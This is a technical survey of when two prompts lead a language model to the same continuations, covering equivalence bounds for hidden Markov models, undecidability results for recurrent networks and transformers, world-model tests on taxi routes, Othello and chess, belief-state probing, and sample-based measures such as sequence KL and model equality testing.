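A machine with only two hidden states can have infinitely many continuation classes. Suppose that in state P, the machine writes "a" and then either stays in P or moves to state Q, with equal probability. In Q, it either writes "a" and stays or writes "b" and returns to P, also with equal probability. After a "b", the machine is certainly in P. After m more a's, it is in Q with probability m/(m+1), so the next token is "b" with probability m/(2m+2). This probability is different for every m (0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and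 so on), so each m gives a separate class, and partition refinement on classes of prompts would never finish.

There is still a finite bound on how far we need to look, because the probabilities of strings follow from linear algebra. Write s_u for the row of n probabilities that the machine is in each state after prompt u. For each token t, let M_t be the n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine, when in state i, writes t and moves to state j. The probability of a string w = w₁ … w_ℓ after u is then

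p(w | u) = s_u M_{w₁} … M_{w_ℓ} 1,

where the final 1 is a column of ones, which adds up the probabilities over all the states where the machine might end. Let d = s_u − s_v, and write M_w for the product of the matrices along w. The two prompts are continuation equivalent exactly when d M_w 1 = 0 for every string w.

The vectors d M_w for all strings w of up to k tokens span a space. As with the groups in partition refinement, if increasing k by one does not enlarge this space, no further increase will. If d is zero, the prompts already match on every continuation. Otherwise the space has dimension one at k = 0 and can have dimension at most n, so it reaches its full size by k = n−1. If every string of up to n−1 tokens has the same probability after both prompts, then every vector in the space gives zero when multiplied by the column of ones, so every longer string also has the same probability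 after both prompts.

For a machine with n hidden states, then, (n−1)-step equivalence implies continuation equivalence. No smaller bound works for all such machines, because the first two states of the chain match for n−2 tokens. For the machine with states P and Q, the bound is one token, so the next-token distribution alone separates all its infinitely many classes.

We can compare two machines, with n and n′ states, by placing them side by side and treating them as one machine with n + n′ states. The bound then becomes n + n′ − 1. Zubia and Jansen (2026) state it in this form in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* and credit it to a 1971 theorem by Azaria Paz. *Stability and Complexity of Minimising Probabilistic Automata* (2014) uses the same side-by-side construction for automata that accept each string with some probability.

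Checking every string up to the bound would take far too long. For two machines with 50 states each and two tokens, there are about 6 × 10^29 strings of 99 tokens. Zubia and Jansen explain that Wen-Guey Tzeng's 1992 algorithm avoids this by keeping only a basis of the space and extending each basis vector by each token. In this example, that means at most 100 vectors and 200 candidates. The running time is polynomial in the number of states. *On the Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Probabilistic Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2011) gives an efficient randomised method that also returns a string on which the machines differ, if there is one.

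### When no bound exists

The finite bound depends on the number of states. Many language models before transformers used recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and update a list of numbers called the hidden state. If these numbers have unlimited precision, as they can in theory, there are infinitely many possible hidden states.

Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, prove that equivalence is undecidable for recurrent neural networks. This means no algorithm can correctly determine, for every pair of networks, whether the two give every string the same probability. The result holds even for networks with a single layer and a standard activation function.

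The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether the program eventually halts. Siegelmann and Sontag later showed that a recurrent network can simulate any program, one step per token. Chen and colleagues build a network whose only tokens are "a" and an end marker. The token "a" always scores 0, and the end marker scores 1 at the step when the simulated program halts and 0 at every other step.

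If the program never halts, each token has a probability of 1/2 at every step. If it halts after T steps, the probability of the end marker rises to e/(e+1), or about 0.73, at that step. A trivial network that always gives each token a probability of 1/2 is therefore equivalent to this one if and only if the program never halts, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would also solve the halting problem.

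The theorem about two networks becomes a result about two prompts if we add a neuron that lets the prompt's first token switch the signal from the simulation on or off. The two prompts then match forever if the program never halts, and otherwise match until it halts and differ afterwards. No computable formula can give the number of tokens that are enough to check, because anyone who had one could run the program for that long and find out whether it halts. A search through longer and longer strings will eventually find a difference if one exists, but will never end if there is none.

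Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that equivalence is still undecidable when one of the two models is a finite automaton. Interpretability researchers sometimes extract an automaton from a trained network to explain how the network works, but for networks of this idealised kind, no general procedure can confirm that the automaton matches the network exactly. If the two models are compared only on a finite set of strings, the problem becomes decidable, but they prove that it is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.

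Approximate comparison is easier if the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1 under both models. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that approximating the largest difference in probability on any single string is then decidable. An algorithm can go through the strings until the rest have a total probability below, say, 0.001 under each model, so the two probabilities of any remaining string differ by less than 0.001. This depends on knowing that the probabilities add up to 1, and Chen and colleagues show that whether they do is undecidable for a given network.

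### Finite precision and finite context

The undecidability proofs idealise the model by allowing strings of any length and exact arithmetic on numbers of any length. Marzouk and de la Higuera describe how Siegelmann and Sontag's simulation stores the program's memory as base-4 digits in a single number. Each stored bit takes up one base-4 digit, so a 16-bit fraction holds only eight stored bits, and the simulation fails when the program needs more.

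A recurrent network with limited precision is a finite automaton. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that a network with D hidden numbers of b bits each has at most 2^(bD) states. So equivalence is decidable and the finite bound applies, but the bound is far too large to use. With 1,000 hidden numbers of 16 bits each, it is about 10^4816 tokens.

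A similar result holds for transformers. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether an idealised transformer, which accepts or rejects strings of any length, accepts at least one string. This is true even for transformers with two layers. The proof converts a polynomial with integer coefficients into a transformer that accepts some string exactly when the polynomial has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can always decide whether such a solution exists. Equivalence is therefore undecidable too, because a transformer accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to one that rejects everything.

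At fixed precision, equivalence between transformers is decidable but extremely hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that for transformers in which each attention head reads exactly one position, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems an algorithm can solve with exponential memory. They also construct transformers whose size grows polynomially in a parameter N, but whose shortest accepted string has a length doubly exponential in N. Such a transformer gives the same result as one that rejects everything until the input reaches that length. For scale, 2^(2^N) is about 4.3 billion when N is 5 and about 18 billion billion when N is 6. These are hand-built worst cases, and they don't show that differences in trained models take nearly that long to appear.

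Real language models also have a context window, the maximum number of tokens the network can take as input. Suppose the window holds C tokens and the software drops the oldest token whenever a new one doesn't fit. The next-token distribution then depends only on the last C tokens. In the terms of *The Elusive Present* (Ara, James and Crutchfield, 2015), the process has a Markov order of at most C. After C shared tokens, neither prompt is left in the window, so the inputs are identical, and so is the distribution over everything that follows. C-step equivalence therefore implies continuation equivalence. If the software instead stops when the window is full, the horizon is even shorter, because the prompt takes up some of the space.

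This argument fails if some trace of the prompt stays in the window. Some software keeps the system prompt in place throughout a conversation, or replaces old messages with a summary. A difference between two prompts can then outlast C tokens, because the network still receives different inputs.

Even where the argument works, the guarantee is only theoretical. With a window of 100,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^469,897 continuations that fill the window. No one can check them all, and two prompts that match on a sample of them may still differ on the rest.

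## Whether trained models treat equivalent histories alike

The rules of a board game or the layout of a street map determine which histories are equivalent, so researchers don't need to check every continuation. For example, two Othello openings that lead to the same board allow the same moves for the rest of the game. Researchers can therefore train a model on game records or routes and test whether it allows the same continuations after two equivalent histories.

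In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test that later studies have reused and criticised. They assume that a finite automaton determines which sequences are valid, so the Myhill–Nerode relation gives one class of histories per state. A model recovers the automaton if, after every valid history, it can produce exactly the valid continuations. The definition doesn't depend on how probable each continuation is, so a model could satisfy it and still give a left turn a probability of 90 percent after one history and 10 percent after an equivalent one.

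### Why valid next moves are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if it allows the right next tokens after every valid history. However, they use a game called cumulative Connect-4 to show that a near-perfect next-token score on a large sample can be very weak evidence that a model has recovered the automaton.

Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full. A move is valid if its column has space, so the state is the number of disks in each column. A model that gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the previous moves were, contains no information about the board. But if the grid has 1,000 rows, the model's next move is valid in more than 99 percent of states, because columns are rarely full.

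Any two boards with space in every column allow the same seven next moves. If every column on both boards has at least ten free spaces, all 7^10 sequences of ten moves, about 282 million, are valid on both. In one pair of boards illustrated in the paper, the shortest sequence that is valid on one board but not the other has four moves, and some need 30. The paper puts the number of 29-move sequences valid on both boards at about 8.8 × 10^27. That figure must be too high, since seven columns allow only 7^29, or about 3.2 × 10^24, such sequences, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact count.

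### Compression and distinction

The test has two parts. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. The researchers sample 30 complete continuations from the model after one history and check whether the model accepts each of them after the other. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold ε, set at 0.01. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts all 30 continuations and 0 otherwise. Compression precision is the average score over pairs and states.

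The distinction test compares two histories that lead to different states. It uses the shortest distinguishing continuations, which are valid after the first history and become invalid after the second only at their last token. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that actually distinguish the states.

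The uniform Connect-4 model accepts every continuation after every history. It therefore has perfect compression precision but zero distinction recall, so neither score means much without the other.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues converted taxi rides into strings with an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination. They trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on three datasets: shortest routes, shortest routes with simulated traffic, and random walks.

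| Training data | Valid next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The validity scores are rounded, and no model was perfect. The models were also good at the task itself, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. But that model usually accepted different continuations after two routes to the same place.

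The random-walk model is the most informative case because the training data can't explain its errors. Its compression precision was 100 percent on single-turn continuations but 50 percent on full continuations. So the model allowed the same next turns after both histories in a pair, but often allowed different turns later in the ride. The two routes in each pair have the same length, and in a random walk the rest of the route depends only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of steps so far. A perfect predictor of the data would therefore give both histories the same distribution over continuations.

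A score of 0.50 may sound worse than it is, though, because one rejected continuation out of 30 is enough to fail a pair. If the model disagreed on just 2.3 percent of continuations, a pair would fail about half the time. The result also depends heavily on the threshold, as these scores for the random-walk model from a smaller sample show:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
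|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

No threshold in the table gives a perfect score on both tests, so Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model has not recovered the map. But the test is a poor measure of how far apart two distributions are. At ε = 0.01, a pair of histories fails if a turn has a probability of 0.011 after one and 0.009 after the other, but not if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.02, because both are above the threshold.

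### Detours, Othello and logic puzzles

The differences have practical consequences. Vafa and colleagues had the models generate routes but sometimes replaced the chosen turn with a random valid one. When they replaced 1 percent of turns, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent, and at 10 percent of turns it fell to 8 percent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time with half its turns replaced, and 74 percent of the time with three-quarters replaced. That 74 percent dropped to 51 percent when the replacement was always the valid turn the model ranked lowest.

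The contrast was even sharper in Othello. A model trained on synthetic games had a compression precision of 0.98 and a distinction recall of 1.00, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. When 10 percent of moves were replaced at random, the synthetic-game model still produced valid games 97 percent of the time, while the championship model did so only 5 percent of the time.

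Part of this gap comes from the training data. Strong players avoid bad moves, so a model trained only on their games has little evidence about which unplayed moves are illegal and which are merely bad. The route to a position may also carry information about who is playing, so even a perfect predictor of championship games could give different continuations after two openings that lead to the same board. A low compression score on such data therefore doesn't by itself show that the model failed to learn from it.

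Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. Two sets of clues are equivalent if they leave the same arrangements possible. For each set, the researchers asked a model whether a further clue was consistent with it. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement, but its compression precision was only 0.21. The highest compression precision was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B, although the paper's text says that no model exceeded 40 percent. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are not a guide to how current models would do. The test also compares yes-or-no verdicts, so it doesn't measure how the models' own continuations would differ.

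### A correct map and incorrect routes

Vafa and colleagues used sampled routes to reconstruct the street map that each taxi model seemed to follow. The reconstructed maps included streets with impossible directions, which would have to pass over other streets. They concluded that the models' internal picture of the city was incoherent. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same random-walk model and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy from the model's internal vectors at one layer. When they edited the vector for the current position, the model's next moves changed to suit the new location.

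They then examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. Both routes in every pair decoded to the correct shared intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The model represented both histories as ending at the same place, and the errors arose later in the ride. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away. Compression precision fell from 0.983 to 0.167, while both routes still decoded correctly in 99.8 percent of cases.

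Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to interference. The model has to represent far more intersections than it has dimensions, so their vectors overlap. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far off, the signal for the true position weakens and noise grows. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest, which makes an illegal turn more likely. Removing the noise cut the probability the model gave to illegal turns by 63 to 90 percent, depending on the type of failure.

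The overlap partly reflects which turns are legal at each intersection. The researchers sorted intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns. For 91 percent of intersections, the internal vector was closer in direction to the average of its own group than to that of any other. Confusing two intersections in the same group does no harm on the next turn, and the model usually corrects its position before the mistake matters.

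This undermines the claim that the model lacks a map, but not the finding about its behaviour. The model can internally represent two histories as the same position and still continue them differently.

Other work has tried to avoid the threshold. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and played legal moves against them, chosen to provoke illegal replies. The models trained on large datasets made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time on ordinary test games. Yet the strongest attack provoked an illegal move in 97 percent of games against a model trained on ten million random games. A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, failing in under 40 percent of games after familiar openings, but the rate rose to 86 percent after 60 random opening moves. The results confirm that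 a model can follow the rules almost perfectly on typical sequences and still break them on unusual ones, although the test doesn't compare equivalent histories directly.

Balogh and Jelasity could also decode the board position from their models' final layer, but found that it had little influence on the predicted moves. This seems to conflict with the taxi result, but both findings may be right, because the tasks and methods differ and the taxi model was edited at earlier layers. Being able to decode a state from a model does not show that the model uses it.

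### Belief states

The taxi model contains more information than is needed to predict the next turn. To test this more precisely, researchers use hidden Markov models, for which they can calculate exactly the information needed for perfect prediction. This information is the belief state, a row vector s_u that lists the probability of each hidden state after a prompt u. After a new token t, the belief state becomes s_u M_t divided by the sum of the entries of s_u M_t, where M_t is the token's transition matrix. Different belief states can give the same next-token distribution.

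In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the output of such machines. They used linear regression to test whether they could recover the belief state from the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to.

One of their machines repeats a cycle of three bits. The first two are random, and the third is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Suppose one history stops at the end of a cycle and another stops after a first bit of 0. The next bit is random in both cases, so the two are one-step equivalent. If both histories continue with a 0, the bit after that is random for the first history but must be 0 for the second.

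This process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token distribution. The trained transformer represented even these states differently. Distances between the true belief states explained 95 percent of the variation in distances between their internal representations, while differences in next-token probabilities explained only 31 percent. Shai and colleagues found the full set of distinctions only when they combined all the layers, not in any single layer. The last layer doesn't have to encode them all, because later positions can draw on the cached keys and values from every layer.

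Training on the next token preserves a distinction that doesn't affect the next token because the training loss adds up the errors at every position. A network that lost the first bit of each cycle would have to guess the third, which would add one bit of loss every three tokens. In general, any difference between two futures eventually changes some next-token distribution, and a network that has discarded the difference will have a higher loss there.

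However, this argument only requires the information to be available somewhere. A recurrent network has to carry it forward in its hidden state, whereas a transformer can look back at earlier tokens. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that next-token training therefore gives a transformer no reason to compress its history. They add a second training objective, predicting the next final hidden state from the current one and the next token. They prove that if a model meets both objectives perfectly, its final hidden state determines the distribution over the whole future. As with continuation equivalence, a feature does this if it determines the next-token distribution and its next value depends only on its current value and the new token. Predicting several tokens at once may also help. It raised compression precision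 on the taxi routes in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026).

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the work to six open models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families. Without training them further, they gave each model 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models and examined the later positions. Linear regression recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of hidden Markov models, the language models' internal vectors contained more information about the belief state than the true next-token probabilities did. Replacing the belief state inside a model also moved its next prediction towards the one implied by the new belief state.

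Balcells and colleagues' results are less clear on longer continuations. They could change the belief state without changing the next-token distribution, but they say it is unresolved whether this extra information affects later predictions. They also selected machines that the models could predict well. So the evidence that large models contain information about later tokens is stronger than the evidence that they use it.

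### The extended logit matrix

A third approach uses only the model's outputs and needs no known automaton. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, arrange a model's predictions in a large table called the extended logit matrix. Each row is a history h, and each column is a future f together with a possible next token z. The entry is

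L(h, (f, z)) = log p(z | hf) − the average of log p(z′ | hf) over all tokens z′.

Subtracting the average loses no information, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If the columns cover every possible future, two histories have the same row exactly when they are continuation equivalent. One-step equivalence compares only the columns where the future is empty.

The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding. If the rank is d, then d numbers are enough to describe a history for the purpose of predicting its future. Rank is different from the number of equivalence classes. If the row for c is the average of the rows for a and b, the three histories can all be inequivalent while the rank is only two. Rank measures how many independent ways histories can differ, and even a model of rank one could have infinitely many classes.

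The full matrix is too large to compute, so Golowich and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from sources such as Wikipedia, and kept 50 likely tokens for each future. They calculated the singular values, which measure how much each additional dimension contributes. In OLMo-7b, an open language model, the i-th singular value fell roughly in proportion to i^(−0.536). When the exponent is above 1/2, a fixed rank gives a fixed relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes, but when it is below 1/2, the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. Most of the trained models they tested were slightly above 1/2, while an untrained network had an exponent of 0.374.

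"Low rank" describes how the matrix scales, and doesn't mean that a few dimensions are enough to describe a model well. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) measured the average error for OLMo2-1b at ranks from 5 to 500 in a follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. The error fell roughly as d^(−0.1), where d is the rank. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many dimensions. The number of independent kinds of history that a model distinguishes therefore rises steeply as the error tolerance shrinks.

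The low rank is still useful for generating text. Golowich and colleagues wrote the row for a target prompt as a combination of rows for other histories, then generated 15 tokens by combining the model's predictions after those histories, without ever giving the model the target prompt. The result stayed closer to the model's real distribution than their comparison methods did, even when the other histories were scrambled nonsense. When they instead chose the combination to match only the next-token scores, the method worked well for the first token but much worse for later ones, because the next-token scores contained too little information to identify the model's predictions for the following 14 tokens.

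### Separating histories and merging them

All three lines of evidence show that trained models distinguish histories by more than their next token, but there is less evidence that they treat equivalent histories alike. The random-walk taxi model had near-perfect distinction scores but failed half the compression tests. Belief-state experiments also show distinction more clearly than equal treatment. A regression can find the part of an internal vector that tracks the belief state, but the rest of the vector can still differ between equivalent histories, and Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that it almost always does. These differences may or may not affect the output.

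The results also use different standards of closeness. Belief-state regressions and low-rank errors are averages, so they can look good even if a model goes badly wrong on a few continuations. The compression test checks for a single failure among 30, and the chess attacks search for the worst case. A model can therefore have an accurate internal state and a nearly low-rank matrix but a poor compression score.

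A capable model will probably respond similarly to two prompts that describe the same situation when the continuation is short and familiar, but this is less certain when it is long or unusual. Training on varied routes to the same state seems to help, judging by the random walks and the synthetic Othello games. An agent whose tools return unexpected results is more like the taxi after a detour. None of these experiments measured the distance between two equivalent histories' distributions over whole continuations, so they leave open how large the difference becomes.

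## Measuring the distance between two prompts over many tokens

No one can compute the exact distance between two prompts over long continuations, because there are far too many to sum over. Researchers estimate it from samples, using several measures that can give conflicting results for the same pair of prompts. Some measures require the model's probabilities, while others need only the texts it generates.

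### Sequence KL

Sequence KL is the KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts, and it equals a sum of next-token divergences. Let a and b be the two prompts and y₁ … y_T a text of T tokens, and write y_<t for the tokens before position t. By the product rule, the log-ratio of the text's two probabilities is a sum over its tokens:

log [p(y | a) / p(y | b)] = Σ log [p(y_t | a, y_<t) / p(y_t | b, y_<t)],

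where t runs from 1 to T. Sequence KL is the average of this sum over texts sampled after a. Now take one position t and hold the earlier tokens fixed. The average of the t-th term over the possible values of y_t is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. Averaging over the earlier tokens as well gives the chain rule:

KL(a ‖ b) = Σ E[ KL( p(· | a, y_<t) ‖ p(· | b, y_<t) ) ],

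where E is the average over prefixes y_<t sampled after a. This is why each token after the first added log 2 in the repeat-or-toss example.

No term in the sum is negative, so sequence KL never decreases as the horizon gets longer. The next-token divergence at the prompt is only the first term.

The prefixes come only from a's rollouts, so the direction matters. Suppose a model insults the user in 10 percent of replies after b but only one in a million after a, and its replies are otherwise the same. KL(a ‖ b) is about 0.11, because a's rollouts almost never contain an insult, while KL(b ‖ a) is about 1.06. A tester who samples only from a could easily conclude that the two prompts are close.

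### Estimating it from samples

The usual estimate of sequence KL is the average log-ratio over a sample of texts generated after a. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that this estimate is right on average but noisy. It can even be negative, although the true divergence can't be. The paper compares two models, but the same math applies to two prompts.

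For example, the divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads nine times in ten is 0.51. The log-ratio is −0.59 when the fair coin lands heads and 1.61 when it lands tails, so an estimate from one toss is negative half the time. For sequences of 100 tosses, the divergence is 51, and an estimate from a single sequence has a standard deviation of 11.

Amini and colleagues propose a better estimate. It still samples texts after prompt a, but at each position it replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. The network has already computed both distributions, so this requires no extra runs. In the coin example, the estimate is 51 every time. With a language model, the estimate still varies because different sampled texts contain different prefixes, but they prove that its variance is never higher than that of the usual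 method. The estimate also can't be negative. However, it requires full next-token distributions, which testers can get from an open model but often not from a commercial service.

### Garbled prompts that come close

Melamed and colleagues used the usual estimate to compare natural prompts with garbled ones. In the five examples they highlight, the garbled prompts diverged from the originals by 1.6 to 4.4, while GPT-4's readable versions diverged by 12.9 to 19.4. For example, the original prompt "Describe the star formation process" was 16.3 away from "What leads to the creation of new stars?" and 4.4 away from a string of word fragments in several scripts.

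GPT-4 guessed its versions from the outputs rather than paraphrasing the original prompts. Across 100 prompts, garbled strings that started from a GPT-4 guess were closer to the original than GPT-4's guesses in 92 percent of comparisons, but strings that started from arbitrary tokens were closer in only 54 percent. Some readable versions were very close to the original. For example, "Explain the meaning of" was only 1.2 away from "What is the meaning behind the phrase" when both were followed by the same quotation. The results therefore show that a readable prompt with a similar meaning can be far from the original, but not that readable prompts usually are.

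The garbled prompts are also close to the originals only in relative terms. A divergence of 3.7, as in the soil example, means that the original prompt's outputs are, as a geometric average, about 40 times more probable under the original prompt than under the garbled one. Unless a few unusual outputs account for most of that average, someone who knew both prompts could often tell from one output which had produced it. Melamed and colleagues chose KL partly because Pinsker's inequality uses it to give an upper limit on total variation distance, √(KL/2). Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so this limit is informative only when the divergence is below 2. Of the five garbled prompts, only the one at 1.6 is below 2, and its limit is 0.89.

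A small edit can also affect two closely matched prompts differently. When Melamed and colleagues replaced a single token in a prompt with a placeholder, the outputs usually changed more for the garbled prompts than for the natural ones.

A later paper, *Evil twins are not that evil* (Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), found that such prompts are less mysterious than they look. The researchers recorded how the open model Pythia-6.9B continued passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token strings that produced the same continuations. The last token of these strings often led naturally into the continuation, and the researchers could almost never replace it without changing the continuation. They could delete about 20 percent of the tokens with no effect on the continuation. Some of the remaining tokens were keywords loosely related to the continuation, and others were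 fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace.

Their standard for a match was much looser than a small sequence KL, because the two prompts only had to give the same greedy continuation, which averaged 8.4 tokens. Natural prompts also have many equivalents by this standard. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61 percent of the tokens in the original passages without changing the continuation. A passage that has lost most of its tokens would probably produce quite different text from the original over a longer continuation, or under sampling.

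Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, returned to sequence KL, measuring the divergence between a full prompt and the same prompt with one token deleted. One token usually had a much larger effect than the others, and it was often the final punctuation mark. In "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", deleting the full stop gave a divergence of 14.8, while deleting "Tom" gave 7.7, probably because without the full stop the model may continue the same sentence instead of starting a new one. Two prompts can therefore have a large sequence KL without differing much in meaning.

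In the same study, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors distinguished garbled prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, even though the paired prompts led to similar outputs. Distances between internal states are therefore a poor substitute for distances between outputs.

### Averaging over length

Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, divide the log-ratio by the length of the text. They sample 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens after each of two prompts, u and v, and score all 40 after both. For a continuation y of m tokens, they compute

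| (1/m) Σ log [p(y_i | u, y_<i) / p(y_i | v, y_<i)] |,

and the distance between u and v is the average over the 40 continuations. Using texts from both prompts makes the measure symmetric, so the order of the prompts doesn't matter.

Liu and colleagues tested the distance on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They used each sentence as a prompt and checked whether the distances ranked the pairs in the same order as the human ratings. With the open model Falcon-7B, the rank correlation averaged 0.657, compared with 0.224 for a baseline that compared only the next-token distributions after the two sentences. They explain that common words such as "The" are likely to follow almost any sentence, whatever it means. The baseline also used a different formula for distance, so the extra tokens may not account for the whole gap, but scores did rise with the length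 of the continuations when the formula stayed the same.

For ranking sentences by meaning, 10 to 20 continuations of 10 to 20 tokens each gave most of the possible improvement. A few short samples are enough for this task because the topic of a sentence usually shows in the next few words, and errors in individual distances partly cancel out over many pairs. The result doesn't mean that 20 short samples are enough to compare two prompts whose outputs differ in one reply in a thousand, or only after 500 tokens.

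The choice of continuations also affected the results. On a validation set, the method scored 74.7 with continuations of the two sentences being compared, but 49.4 with a fixed set of 20 continuations of other sentences. Adding "This sentence implies" after every sentence raised the average score of another model, LLaMA-13B, from 65.3 to 77.8. The measured distance therefore depends on any text between the prompts and the sampled continuations.

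Averaging over length can hide a single important difference. Two prompts might lead to the same reply except for the last digit of a code. If the digit in a given reply has a probability of 0.999 after one prompt and 0.0001 after the other, the log-ratio for the whole reply is about 9.2, however long the reply is. The average per token is 0.46 for a reply of 20 tokens, 0.046 for 200 and 0.0046 for 2,000, yet anyone who checks the last digit can tell the prompts apart almost every time.

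In the repeat-or-toss example, by contrast, the per-token sequence KL from A to B approaches log 2, or 0.69, because the predictions under the two prompts keep differing. A per-token average works well for differences that recur throughout a text, such as its language or tone, but poorly for those that occur once, such as a wrong account number or a command that deletes a file.

Differences can also cancel within a text, because Liu and colleagues take the absolute value only after averaging. If one token is ten times more likely after u and a later one is ten times more likely after v, the text adds nothing to the distance.

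### Tests that need only the texts

Sometimes a tester can see the generated texts but not their probabilities. A two-sample test takes a set of texts from each source and checks whether the sets differ more than chance would explain. Many of these tests use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a kernel, a rule k that scores the similarity of two texts:

MMD = E k(two texts from a) + E k(two texts from b) − 2 E k(one text from each),

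where E is again an average. The MMD is above zero if texts from the same source are more similar, on average, than texts from different sources. To see whether the value is larger than chance would explain, the tester can mix all the texts together, deal them at random into two new sets and recompute the MMD, repeating this many times. If the original value is higher than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the test rejects the hypothesis that the two sources are the same.

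Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test to check whether companies that sell access to open models serve the model they advertise. They compared several kernels:

- The one-hot kernel scores 1 if two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. With enough samples it detects any difference, but long texts almost never repeat, so in practice nearly every score is 0.
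- The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. It gives useful scores even when no two texts are identical.

The test worked best with the Hamming kernel. With 25 prompts, an average of ten samples per prompt and texts of up to 50 tokens, its median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4 percent. The differences included watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services.

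However, Gao and colleagues show that the Hamming kernel compares only the token frequencies at each position, so it misses any difference in how tokens at different positions depend on each other. In the repeat-or-toss example, two texts of length T match at T/2 positions on average, whichever prompts they come from. The MMD is therefore T/2 + T/2 − 2 × T/2 = 0, and no number of samples will reveal a difference. With the one-hot kernel, the MMD is 1/2 − 2^(−T), which is 0 at T = 1 and 0.25 at T = 2. The one-hot kernel was weaker in Gao and colleagues' tests, but it works better here because A can produce only two texts, so samples from A often match exactly.

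The Hamming kernel can also exaggerate a trivial difference. If one prompt's replies add "Sure" at the start but are otherwise the same as the other's, every later token shifts to a later position, and far fewer positions match.

Passing such a test is weak evidence that two distributions are the same. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the test always detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B but detected the 8-bit version only 8 percent of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5 percent. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power stayed below 0.2 for smaller models under quantization. It also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, so a failed test doesn't always mean someone has changed the model. For the same reason, a tester comparing two prompts should run both on the same system.

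Newer tests use more information or compare something other than text. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that uses a trusted copy of the model to score one text from the service and about 100 from the trusted copy itself. If the two models are the same, the service's text is equally likely to take any rank among the others. *PromptSplit*, by Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, uses kernels on pairs of prompts and outputs to find the kinds of prompt on which two models disagree. It doesn't sample repeatedly from each prompt, so it is better suited to surveying many prompts than to comparing two closely.

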